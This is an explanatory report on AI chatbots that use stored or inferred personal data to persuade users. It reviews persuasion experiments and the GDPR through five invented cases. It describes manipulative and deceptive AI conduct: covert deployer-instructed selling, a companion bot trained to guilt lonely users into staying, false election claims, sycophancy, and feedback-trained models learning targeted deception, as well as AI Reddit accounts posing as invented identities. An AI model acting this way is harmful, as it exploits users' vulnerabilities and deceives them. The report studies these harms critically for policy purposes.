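# Regulating AI systems that use personal data to change what users believe

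## How an AI system can use personal data to change a belief

A conversational AI system is a program, such as ChatGPT, that answers people in ordinary language. Many of these systems store information about their users and tailor answers to it, so users do not have to explain the same job, diet or illness each time. This information can also make an answer more persuasive. People now ask these systems about debts, illnesses, loneliness and elections, and a persuasive answer may change what they believe about these subjects.

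Governments have long regulated persuasion, mostly where it leads to a sale. In the European Union, data protection law governs the use of personal information, consumer law governs selling, and newer statutes govern the design of online services and some uses of AI. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and several states have added their own laws. Legislators wrote few of these rules to address attempts to change opinions. Lawyers, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how far the rules apply to a chatbot that changes a person's mind, and whether they should apply at all.

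Concern about using personal data to manipulate people predates chatbots. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum wrote *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a data firm accused of profiling voters and aiming advertisements at their "inner demons". Unlike those advertisements, a chatbot can react to the person reading, and humans review very few of its exchanges with users. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* that a chatbot can adjust to each thing a user types and can work over a long period in steps too small to notice.

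### Belief change, persuasion, manipulation and deception

Belief change is a shift in what a person holds to be true or right, whether or not they act on it. Experimenters often measure it with a slider. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, asked people to rate statements such as "Overworking can improve life outcomes" from 0 to 100, before and after talking with a chatbot. Someone who moves from 30 to 50 has changed a belief even if she keeps working the same hours.

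Persuasion is influencing a person's beliefs or choices by any means, fair or unfair. El-Sayed and colleagues use the word in this wide sense and reserve "rational persuasion" for influence through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. (Usage varies: when Susser and colleagues write "persuasion", they mean only the rational kind.)

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits weaknesses in a person's reasoning, though philosophers have not settled on a definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most accounts treat it as a way of bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. In an influential account, Susser and colleagues define it as hidden influence, in which the manipulator intentionally and covertly steers a decision by exploiting the target's vulnerabilities. Covertness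 seems to be a common feature of manipulation but a poor test for it, because nagging and guilt trips are usually obvious to the target and most people still call them manipulative. A chatbot's reproach every time a user says goodbye, for example, is not hidden.

Deception is causing a false belief through false or misleading statements or omissions. Many philosophers also require intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* explains that, on their view, a person who passes on a mistake in good faith misleads her listener without deceiving him.

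These concepts overlap, and the overlaps cause much of the legal difficulty. A true statement can be manipulative. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when the surgeon gives its 90% survival rate than when the surgeon gives its 10% death rate, although the two figures are equivalent. A true statement can also be used to deceive, which philosophers call paltering. For example, an AI assistant might correctly tell a borrower that a loan carries no interest for three months, but not mention the interest charged afterward, so that she will think the loan is cheap.

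A false statement may be an honest mistake. An assistant that repeats a drug dosage doctors have since revised will give the user a false belief, though nobody meant to mislead them. Some cases fall between an honest mistake and a lie. The philosopher Thomas Carson counts it as deception when someone deliberately convinces another person that a bridge is safe without knowing whether it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. A company that instructs its chatbot to reassure customers, and never checks whether the reassurance is true, is in much the same position.

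El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, the damage that manipulation does to a person's ability to decide for herself, from outcome harm, which is any harm that follows. Either can occur without the other. Sound arguments might persuade someone to serve a nutritious meal to a child with an allergy nobody knew about, and manipulation can lead to a good result. A law that covers only outcome harm will therefore miss manipulation that leaves no visible injury, but enforcing a law that covers only process harm will require judging the quality of arguments.

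### How personal data reaches the model

In ordinary use, a language model does not change with each conversation. For every reply, the software around it assembles a text called the context, which contains instructions from the deployer (the company that offers the system to users), any information retrieved about the user, and the conversation so far. The model generates its reply from that text. Berrick and Gray (2025) add in *Concepts in AI Governance* that developers can also build personal data into the model itself by training it further, but most personalisation happens in the context.

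The simplest source of personal data is the chat. A user who asks whether she can miss a rent payment has disclosed something about her finances, even if she doesn't think of it as data. According to *Beyond PII* (2025), humanlike traits and persuasive conversational strategies make users more likely to disclose more than they intend.

Stored memory carries those disclosures into later conversations. When OpenAI added memory to ChatGPT in April 2024, the system saved notes mainly when given a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip. In April 2025 the company added a background process that draws on past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a 2026 version that extends this process to build and update a picture of the user from many conversations without being asked. That picture can draw on past chats, saved notes, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to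 OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, and can include sensitive details. Users can read and correct a summary, but it omits some of the information the system can use.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, repeated short political statements to ChatGPT up to ten times, and it saved none of them to memory. They then discussed abortion with it, and on the eighth message it saved a short paragraph about the user's views on abortion law, men in power and education. After that, it immediately saved a one-sentence statement about diversity programmes. ChatGPT can also use memory and past chats to personalise ads, through a setting shown in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, though OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

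The system can also use a profile from outside the chat. The user may supply it, for example by uploading bank statements to get help with a budget, or the deployer may buy one or already hold one. Susser and colleagues describe how data collectors compile profiles, often with thousands of data points per person, covering finances, employment and purchases. Using a profile in a chatbot takes little engineering, because the deployer only has to place a summary in the context before the user's first message. Shen and colleagues did something similar in an experiment where participants filled in a questionnaire on demographics, values and personality, and the chatbot used their answers in some conditions.

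Inferred data are information about a person that an AI system works out without being told. Data protection law covers much of this activity under its concept of profiling. *Beyond PII* reviews research finding that language models can estimate a writer's location, age, income and sex from ordinary text. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that this leakage can build up over repeated conversations. The guesses may be crude, as in Berrick and Gray's example of a system that assumes a user is poor because of the region she lives in. Even if that guess is wrong, it shapes the answer she gets.

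### How the data shapes the reply

Sometimes the deployer gives an AI system instructions, which the user never sees, to use the data in its context to promote a particular belief. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested the effect of such hidden instructions by having people choose an e-book through a chatbot and secretly marking a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When the chatbot merely listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of participants picked one. When its instructions told it to push those books, 61.2% did. The chatbots had no stored profile of the shoppers, so the study measures the effect of the instructions but not what personal data would add. When the instructions also told the chatbot to hide its purpose, the share fell to 40.7%, and only about one participant in seven reported noticing any bias.

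An instruction can lead an AI system to manipulate users without mentioning manipulation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave the model a covert goal in both test conditions but told it to use manipulative techniques in only one. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a hidden objective alone moved people towards harmful options nearly as well as explicit psychological strategies did. If that finding holds up, a deployer could get a model to manipulate users just by setting a sales target, and its written instructions would look innocent to an investigator.

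Training can also push a system in this direction without any instruction. Developers often train models on signals of what users like, and companies have a commercial reason to care how long people stay. Berrick and Gray observe that providers know personalisation can lengthen sessions and raise sales. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that models trained on feedback from simulated users could develop harmful behaviour aimed at particular users. Real users might have reacted differently, so the experiment shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often it happens in products.

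A milder version of the problem is excessive agreement, which researchers call sycophancy. One common explanation is that human raters reward flattery and models learn from the ratings. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), a team at Meta, examined this in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. In three collections of human ratings, raters did favour the more agreeable reply, but by only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and often when agreement was right. The team found another possible source in automated grading, where a second model scores replies during training. When the grading criteria emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, a small model endorsed claims it should have challenged about 3 points more often than when the criteria played those values down. The effect is modest and was found in a single model, but it suggests that developers could make a model sycophantic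 without intending to.

The influence may also be an unintended effect of personalisation. In the same study, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links memory profiles to more agreement, though not in every model. But in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), personalisation barely changed how often eight of nine models agreed with users' wrong answers to exam-style questions, while it made replies to open-ended questions more emotionally validating. Personalisation plausibly has the most effect on questions without a definitive answer, including those about political and personal beliefs.

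Political answers can also shift in this way. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu gave ChatGPT their invented users' views on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, but not the party they supported, then asked about other subjects. Users with Republican-style views got more about the economy and local matters, while users with Democratic-style views got more about democracy and global matters. The study used three accounts and a model that OpenAI has since replaced, and replies vary from one run to the next, so it is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

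### Five test cases

The following invented cases all involve personal data and a change of belief, but they differ in who wants the change and how it happens.

In Case A, a user has told a shopping assistant about an overdue credit card and her fear of losing her flat. The deployer earns a commission on loans and has instructed the assistant to sell them. The assistant brings up the flat and describes borrowing as the way to stop worrying. She comes to believe that a costly loan is her best option and takes it. Susser and colleagues anticipated a version of this in 2019, in which banks target financially desperate people with high-interest loans.

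Case B is a companion chatbot, which simulates a friendship or other personal relationship. Its user has told it that she is lonely. Because its developer trained it to prolong conversations, it brings up her loneliness whenever she is about to leave and suggests that other people would not understand her as well as it does. She comes to believe this, talks to it for longer and sees less of her friends, though she may never pay for anything.

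In case C, a general assistant has inferred from a man's past questions that he is afraid of crime. An undisclosed sponsor has paid the deployer to turn voters against a candidate. When the man asks about the election, the assistant dwells on violent incidents, blames the candidate for them, and makes some false claims. The man comes to believe that the candidate is dangerous.

Case D keeps the man, his fear and the candidate, but removes the sponsor and the falsehoods. The assistant selects material to suit what it has inferred about him. Every statement is accurate, but most of the answer is about crime and the candidate's other policies barely appear. He reaches the same conclusion, though nobody asked for that result. Whether this is manipulation depends on the definition. Susser and colleagues require intent, which is absent here. El-Sayed and colleagues ask whether an output is likely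 to persuade by exploiting biases in a way that degrades a person's decision-making, and the assistant's answer might well meet that test.

In Case E, a man has stopped taking his blood pressure tablets because he wrongly believes that garlic does the same job. The assistant knows from earlier chats that his father had a stroke and that he distrusts drug companies. It therefore explains the risk of stroke and fairly describes trials that no drug company funded, and he changes his mind. The assistant has used his health data, his family history and a fear to alter a belief, much as in the other cases. A ban on using personal data to change beliefs would forbid this kind of tailoring, although El-Sayed and colleagues see little inherent harm in it and argue that fitting rational arguments to the listener can even be a responsibility.

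Whether a rule applies usually depends on the data, the purchase, the interface or the harm, and rarely on the change in belief. Data protection law applies when somebody processes personal data, which happens in all five cases, including the helpful one. EU consumer law covers decisions about products, so it fits the loan far better than the election. Rules on dark patterns cover designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. The EU's ban on manipulative AI applies only if the practice causes significant harm or is likely to, as Akbulut and colleagues note. The man in case D changed his mind about whom to vote for without buying anything, clicking on a misleading button or losing money.

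## What experiments show about personalised persuasion

A chatbot with data showing that a voter fears crime might change his mind by using that data, or by making arguments that would have persuaded most people. Rules on personal data can remove only the first kind of influence. To measure it, researchers have to give a model the same persuasive task with and without information about the person, and for a long time few did. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalisation. There are now enough studies to give a rough estimate of this influence, at least for short conversations about politics.

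### Debates and conversations about politics

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate online about questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Participants first answered a survey on their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Each then argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent could read the survey answers, and the researchers instructed GPT-4 to use them to build more convincing arguments. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

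When GPT-4 had the survey answers, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81% higher than in a debate between two people without them. It is easy to read this as the effect of personal data, but the comparison changes both the debater and the data. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the answers isolates the data, and there the odds were 49% higher, with a confidence interval running from 3% lower to 128% higher. The original article called this difference statistically significant. In an *Author Correction* (2026), the researchers reported a calculation error and withdrew the claim that personalised GPT-4 strongly outperformed the generic version. They blame the small sample, which is plausible, because each of the four main conditions had only 150 debates. The result is compatible with no benefit at all and with a large one. (Human debaters who could read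 the answers did no better than those who could not.)

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments large enough to detect small effects. In these experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models, each instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

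The team tried three ways of using personal data. The simplest put the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it into the model's instructions. Another trained the model on earlier conversations together with the participants' attitudes and nine facts about them, such as age and party. The most elaborate gave all of this information to a separate model, which scored possible replies and chose the one to send based on which it predicted would persuade that person most. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point. The effect without personalisation was 8.5 points, according to the version of the paper written for *Science*, so using personal data increased it by about 5%.

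Other changes had much larger effects. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence made it 2.3 points more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. Information seems to be the common factor, as each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the models that made more claims also got more of them wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not appear to have made the models more persuasive, though. When researchers told one model to make information up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

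In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether talking to a chatbot changed people's support for candidates in three national elections. In the United States, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump and tailored its arguments to preferences they had stated. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that support for the promoted candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100. They put the usual effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of vote choice, which is a slightly different measure but allows a rough comparison.

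The Polish part of the study is the most useful on personal data, because Lin and colleagues also tested chatbots that did not personalise and chatbots that avoided facts. With the standard chatbot, people who had talked to one candidate's advocate ended up 9.9 points apart from people who had talked to his opponent's. Removing personalisation narrowed the gap by 1.6 points, well within the margin of error, while removing facts narrowed it by 7.7. Personalisation may have more effect on turnout. Among supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski, the standard chatbot raised the stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points and the unpersonalised one did not. Supporters of his opponent, Karol Nawrocki, showed no such pattern, so the difference may well be due to chance.

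Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, got a similar result in the United States. Neither messages customised to the reader nor messages that invited interaction were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

### Conspiracy theories and the Reddit experiment

Demographic facts are a crude guide to why somebody believes something. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tailored arguments to people's own reasons instead. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then used each description to argue against the theory over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later.

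This resembles Case E, in which the assistant talks a man out of his mistaken belief about garlic, and it is probably the best evidence that this kind of tailoring can do good. It does not show how much the tailoring contributed, because the control group talked about something unrelated and nobody received a good generic rebuttal. In a follow-up, *Just the facts* (2025), the same researchers varied the model's instructions, and the effect disappeared only when they told it to persuade without facts and evidence. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o could raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as well as it could lower it. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its ability to raise belief.

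Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who, unlike the participants above, had not agreed to take part in a study. They used AI-run accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Some comments were generic. For others, a second model guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts, and the commenting model used those guesses. The researchers measured persuasion by the "deltas" that forum users award to comments that change their minds.

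The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* reported that personalised AI comments earned a delta, the mark users give a comment that changed their view, 18% of the time. Generic AI comments earned one 17% of the time, and human comments about 3%. The researchers presented this as evidence that AI could be three to six times as persuasive as people. That comparison is weak because ordinary users vary a great deal in how much effort they put into a comment. The comparison between personalised and generic AI comments is more reliable, and it shows that using inferred personal data added almost nothing.

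The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and filed a complaint with the university. They objected that nobody had consented, that the forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and that some accounts had used invented identities, including a rape survivor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers had also falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. The university's ethics commission had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The researchers replied that they had checked every comment before posting it and that the importance of the subject justified breaking the forum's rule. They did not publish the paper, Reddit threatened legal action, and the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

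### Whether users notice, and whether disclosure helps

The Reddit users had little chance of noticing, and the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues suggests that shoppers do little better. When an ordinary search page put sponsored books at the top, 22.4% of participants chose one, barely above the 20% expected by chance. With a chatbot told to promote those books, 61.2% did. The researchers then tried the standard remedy with another group, warning them that the chatbot would promote some products and labelling each of those books "Sponsored". In that group 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, a drop too small to be statistically significant.

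The warning helped people recognise the promotion. Each participant's score was the percentage of the books they named as promoted that really were, or zero if they noticed nothing, and the average score rose from 17.9% to 35.1%. But knowing which books were sponsored seems to have had little influence on what people chose. At the end, the researchers explained the experiment and let everyone reconsider whether to keep the book or take a dollar. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, and it fell just as much among people who had seen the labels all along.

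Transcripts of the conversations suggest a reason. The chatbot's success was associated mostly with describing the other books briefly or raising doubts about them, which a label on the sponsored book does not correct. Success was also associated with tailoring descriptions to the reader, but the researchers did not assign tailoring at random. Readers who talk more about themselves give the model more information to use, and they may be easier to persuade anyway.

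Telling people that they are talking to a machine, or that it wants to persuade them, may not protect them either. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that Lin and colleagues' participants knew the AI would try to change their minds, yet their views still shifted. In the debate study, about three in four of those facing GPT-4 recognised it as an AI, and people who believed their opponent was an AI agreed with it more. This last finding is a correlation, and people may have guessed that their opponent was an AI because its arguments were strong.

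The manipulative techniques an investigator might find in transcripts are a poor guide to influence. Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India discuss public policy, investments or food supplements with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, while a comparison group read cards with one-sided information. On public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, when its instructions called for such cues, compared with 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. Yet the two versions changed minds on policy about equally well, and both did better than the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change. The model had the most influence on investments and the least on food supplements, and results in India differed from those in the other two countries. None of the versions used personal profiles.

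### Why the studies disagree about personal data

When researchers have compared a tailored chatbot with a good generic one, the gain from personal data has mostly been small or impossible to tell from zero. Some studies report a clearer benefit, but this often depends on the comparison they used. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that people rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their own ideology, and were willing to donate slightly more to the politician. But that experiment compared the matched messages with ones written for the opposite ideology.

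Personalisation can look more effective than it is when a study doesn't compare it with a generic message. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested charity appeals that were personalised, generic, or falsely personalised, meaning tailored to somebody unlike the reader. The falsely personalised appeals consistently raised less than the generic ones, and the properly personalised appeals beat the generic ones in one of two studies. A study that compares only matched and mismatched messages will therefore find a benefit even if tailoring only avoids a bad fit. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes a similar problem in a series of political experiments, where personalisation looked like the most effective strategy until the researchers added a non-personalised control group.

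Even the generic chatbot in these experiments can adapt to the person without a profile, because people tell it what they think and why during a nine-minute argument. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Some of that advantage may come from adapting to the person, though a conversation also has room for more arguments. The small gain from personalisation therefore reflects only the benefit of data collected before the conversation, and it could understate how much adapting to the individual matters overall.

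These experiments also used little personal data, only age, party and a paragraph of opinion, whereas a chatbot with stored memory might know about an overdue credit card or a father's stroke. *Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal study, separates personalisation based on past conversations from personalisation based on a survey, a useful distinction for later work on persuasion. But ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers use people's real debts or loneliness against them, and Akbulut and colleagues say that causing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible. Experiments are therefore least able to reproduce the situations that worry regulators most, like Cases A and B.

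The best test so far gives little support to the idea that influence builds up over months of use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), an AI assistant covertly argued against each participant's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. Participants' views hardly moved, even though they had some trust in the assistant, having come to rate it more highly in the weeks before the persuasion began. The study covered only one policy and one assistant, and views on a topic that rarely comes up naturally in conversation may be hard to influence covertly. Still, the result counts against estimating long-term influence by multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations.

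Most of these comparisons used GPT-4, GPT-4o or models of similar age. Developers have since released much stronger models, which might use the same profile to persuade more effectively.

### How long the change lasts

Much of the effect fades within weeks. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first study, between 36% and 42% of the change produced by GPT-4o remained after a month. Lin and colleagues found that US participants kept about a third of their initial shift more than a month later. They estimated this by relating each person's later change to their earlier one. When they compared the two groups at follow-up, the difference in candidate preference was too small to distinguish from zero.

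*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that persuasion faded faster. The AI moved opinions by 12.9 points immediately after the conversation, compared with 7.3 for human persuaders, but by the follow-up these effects had shrunk to 1.9 and 0.4 points. In another experiment in the paper, the AI raised more real money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

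The conspiracy study is the exception, as its effect did not fade over two months. Perhaps people who have heard a detailed rebuttal of their own evidence have less reason to return to their old belief, whereas voters keep hearing from both campaigns. This is a guess that nobody seems to have tested directly.

The fading of a persuasive effect also matters less when the person acts quickly. A borrower who signs for a costly loan an hour after talking to a shopping assistant still has the debt if she changes her mind by the weekend, and a conversation the day before an election can change a vote even if its effect lasts only a day.

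### What this means for lawmakers

If Hackenburg and colleagues' figures carried over to real products, a rule that stopped chatbots from using stored personal data to persuade would leave about 95% of the effect. A political sponsor could comply and still persuade users by choosing a more persuasive model and telling it to argue with facts. Vargiu and Nai therefore argue that regulation should address how developers train and optimise AI systems as well as what the systems say. They expect rules on training objectives, disclosure and political outreach. The e-book results suggest that disclosure would be the weakest of these, at least as a label.

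These figures may not apply, however, to a model that has years of someone's conversations and an instruction to exploit them. Nobody has yet shown what such a model can do, and short experiments on strangers could badly understate it. Lawmakers who wait for a trial showing a large effect might wait a long time, since the most informative trial would be unethical to run. Data rules may therefore be worth having as a precaution, even though the current evidence for them is weak. They also have other justifications, such as privacy.

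An average shift of 3 points could mean that almost everyone moved slightly, or that a few people changed their minds completely and the rest didn't move. In the first case, no individual could show much injury, although the combined effect might decide a close election. In the second, a few people might have a strong complaint, but they couldn't be identified from the average.

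## Profiling and consent in data protection law

The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, is the EU law that comes closest to limiting a chatbot's use of stored information. It covers any company that handles personal data about people in the EU, and breaking its central principles can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It has no rule specifically on persuasion, so its effect on a persuasive conversation has to be worked out article by article. This is easiest to do in Case A, where a shopping assistant uses a woman's overdue credit card and her fear of losing her flat to sell her a loan.

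### Is the conversation profiling?

Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person, and regulators interpret "relating to" broadly. In *The Ghost in the Machine*, Kuss and Leenes (2020) applied the GDPR to agents such as Google's Duplex, which books appointments by phone in a human-sounding voice. They concluded that anything an agent uses to treat one person differently from another is personal data. Under this reading, the woman's remarks about her card are personal data, and so is a guess that she is anxious.

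Article 4(4) defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as her economic situation, health, interests or behaviour. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a business that sorts customers by age or sex to get a statistical overview is not profiling them, because it draws no conclusion about any individual. An assistant that only remembers a fact, such as a shoe size, is probably not profiling either. But an assistant that works out that fear of eviction will make the woman receptive to a loan is predicting her behaviour, which is profiling.

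This could be difficult to prove. A credit agency's evaluation produces a score that an investigator can ask to see, but a language model may make its "evaluation" only while writing a reply. Stored memory makes proof easier, since a summary describing a user as worried about money is a written record.

Profiling can be lawful, but the company needs a lawful basis for it, and the user gains some rights, which the later steps describe.

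### Which lawful basis applies?

Article 6 lists six grounds for processing personal data. Three are realistic for a commercial chatbot: the user's consent, necessity for a contract with her, and the company's legitimate interests, unless her interests override them.

Kuss and Leenes ruled out contract as a legal basis because they were considering people called by somebody else's agent. Chatbot users have usually accepted terms of service, so a deployer can try to rely on contract. The EU Court of Justice limited that basis in 2023, in a case about Meta (C-252/21). The German competition authority had barred Meta from combining Facebook users' data with data from its other services and from outside websites without the users' consent. The Court held that a contract justifies only processing that is objectively indispensable to the service, and that Meta could not rely on legitimate interests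 to personalise advertising without consent. Users must be able to refuse such processing and still get an equivalent service, if necessary for an appropriate fee.

Answering the woman's question requires reading it, but does not require using her debts to sell her a loan. Legitimate interests seem no stronger as a legal basis. The GDPR's recitals accept that direct marketing may be a legitimate interest, but the company must weigh it against the effect on the person, which regulators consider to include distress and fear. According to Kuss and Leenes, a manipulative agent clearly fails this balancing test.

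That leaves consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Telling a chatbot about a debt is not consent to every later use of the information. The deployer could ask users for consent when they sign up, but many people would agree to "personalised suggestions" without much thought. Kuss and Leenes doubt that such consent is properly informed, since few people know what a system can infer from a conversation. The protection therefore depends largely on how specific regulators require the request to be, since few people would agree if told that the assistant will use their worries about money to sell them loans.

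### When do inferences count as sensitive data?

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special categories of data unless an exception applies. These categories include data revealing political opinions, religious beliefs, ethnic origin or trade union membership, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Contract and legitimate interests are not among the exceptions, so a chatbot company will usually need explicit consent.

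In 2022 the Court of Justice decided that the special categories of data in Article 9 of the GDPR include some inferred data (C-184/20). A Lithuanian law required certain officials and heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and the ethics commission published part of each declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. A name is not sensitive in itself, but readers could deduce sexual orientation from it. The Court held that this was enough for Article 9 to apply.

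The Meta ruling went further by applying the prohibition whether or not the inference is correct and whether or not the company set out to obtain sensitive information. If a company cannot separate sensitive from ordinary data when it collects them together, the prohibition covers the whole set. This could be a problem for chatbots with memory, because almost any long chat history will include something about health, religion or politics. Kuss and Leenes had already argued for a precautionary rule requiring companies to get consent for all conversational data, because any conversation might contain something sensitive.

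The list of specially protected categories is a poor guide to which facts a persuader could use to harm someone. It leaves out debt and fear, and it covers loneliness only when the loneliness amounts to a health problem. The facts that the assistant uses against the woman in Case A therefore get only ordinary protection.

### What do fairness and the right to object add?

Article 5(1)(a) of the GDPR requires processing to be lawful, fair and transparent. Fairness is a separate requirement, so it applies even when a company has valid consent. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, interprets fairness to mean that companies must not process data in ways that are unjustifiably detrimental, unexpected or misleading, and must avoid exploiting users' vulnerabilities. Processing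 can be unfair without causing a minimum level of harm.

In 2023 the EDPB and the Irish regulator found that TikTok had broken this principle by nudging children towards settings that made their accounts public. TikTok is challenging the finding before the Court of Justice. That case concerned design that steered children's choices about their own data, so a regulator would have to extend the principle to cover the loan pitch, which steers a choice about money. Kuss and Leenes would support that extension, at least for agents that analyse a person's voice to become more persuasive. The EDPB moved in the same direction in 2019, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, when it warned in a non-binding statement that profiling voters' moods and points of leverage threatened their freedom to think without unseen psychological manipulation.

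Article 21 lets people object to processing that relies on legitimate interests. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. If the purpose is direct marketing, including related profiling, the company must always stop. If the processing relies on consent, the user can withdraw it instead. The woman in Case A could therefore stop the company from using her data to sell her loans if she knew about it, but she might never notice, like most shoppers in the e-book experiment.

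### Is a persuasive reply a decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal effects on a person or "similarly significantly" affect them. No human reviews most chatbot replies, so the harder questions are whether a reply counts as a "decision" and whether it affects the user "significantly".

The Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly in a 2023 case about Schufa, a German credit agency (C-634/21). Schufa calculated the probability that people would repay their debts, and a lender had refused someone a loan based on its score. Schufa argued that only the lender had made a decision, but the Court held that calculating the score was itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, a company could avoid Article 22 by leaving the last step to somebody else.

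A lawyer for the borrower in Case A might argue that the assistant's recommendation is also a decision, because she drew strongly on it. The analogy is imperfect because Schufa's score went to a lender with power over the applicant, whereas the assistant's advice went to the borrower herself, who could have refused the loan. The ruling doesn't settle whether that difference matters.

The argument on significance is stronger. According to the 2018 guidelines, most targeted advertising does not affect people significantly, but it can when the advertiser exploits knowledge of their vulnerabilities. The guidelines give the example of someone in financial difficulty who regularly sees adverts for high-interest loans, signs up and falls further into debt, which is very close to Case A.

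Even if Article 22 applied, it might not help her much. It allows automated decisions with explicit consent, provided that the person can ask for human review and contest the result. These rights are useful when a loan is refused, because a reviewer can still grant it. But a review of the assistant's reply may achieve little once she has believed it and signed.

### The other four cases

The company behind the companion chatbot in Case B has a better claim to rely on contract, because its user signed up for something that behaves like a friend. Remembering her troubles is arguably part of that service, but using them to stop her leaving is not. Months of intimate conversation will also almost certainly include details of her health or sex life, so the company will probably need explicit consent. Article 22 fits poorly because the harm comes from hundreds of replies together and no single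 one affects her much, so she has a better argument under the fairness principle.

The GDPR is strongest against the sponsored attack on a candidate in Case C. Fear of crime is not a political opinion, but using a man's fear to predict how he can be turned against a candidate is close to the processing covered by Article 9 and may fall under it. The deployer has also concealed the sponsor's purpose, which breaches the duty of transparency and would undermine any consent. Separate consent rules cover political advertising. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that automated profiling for political targeting could have a significant effect under Article 22 even where it causes no significant harm under the AI Act. The false claims about the candidate also breach her rights, because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate.

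The argument is much weaker in Case D, which involves no sponsor and no falsehoods. The man may not expect his earlier questions to affect an answer about an election, and unexpected processing can be unfair. But if the deployer has clearly explained its personalisation and he has agreed to it, the answer is probably lawful.

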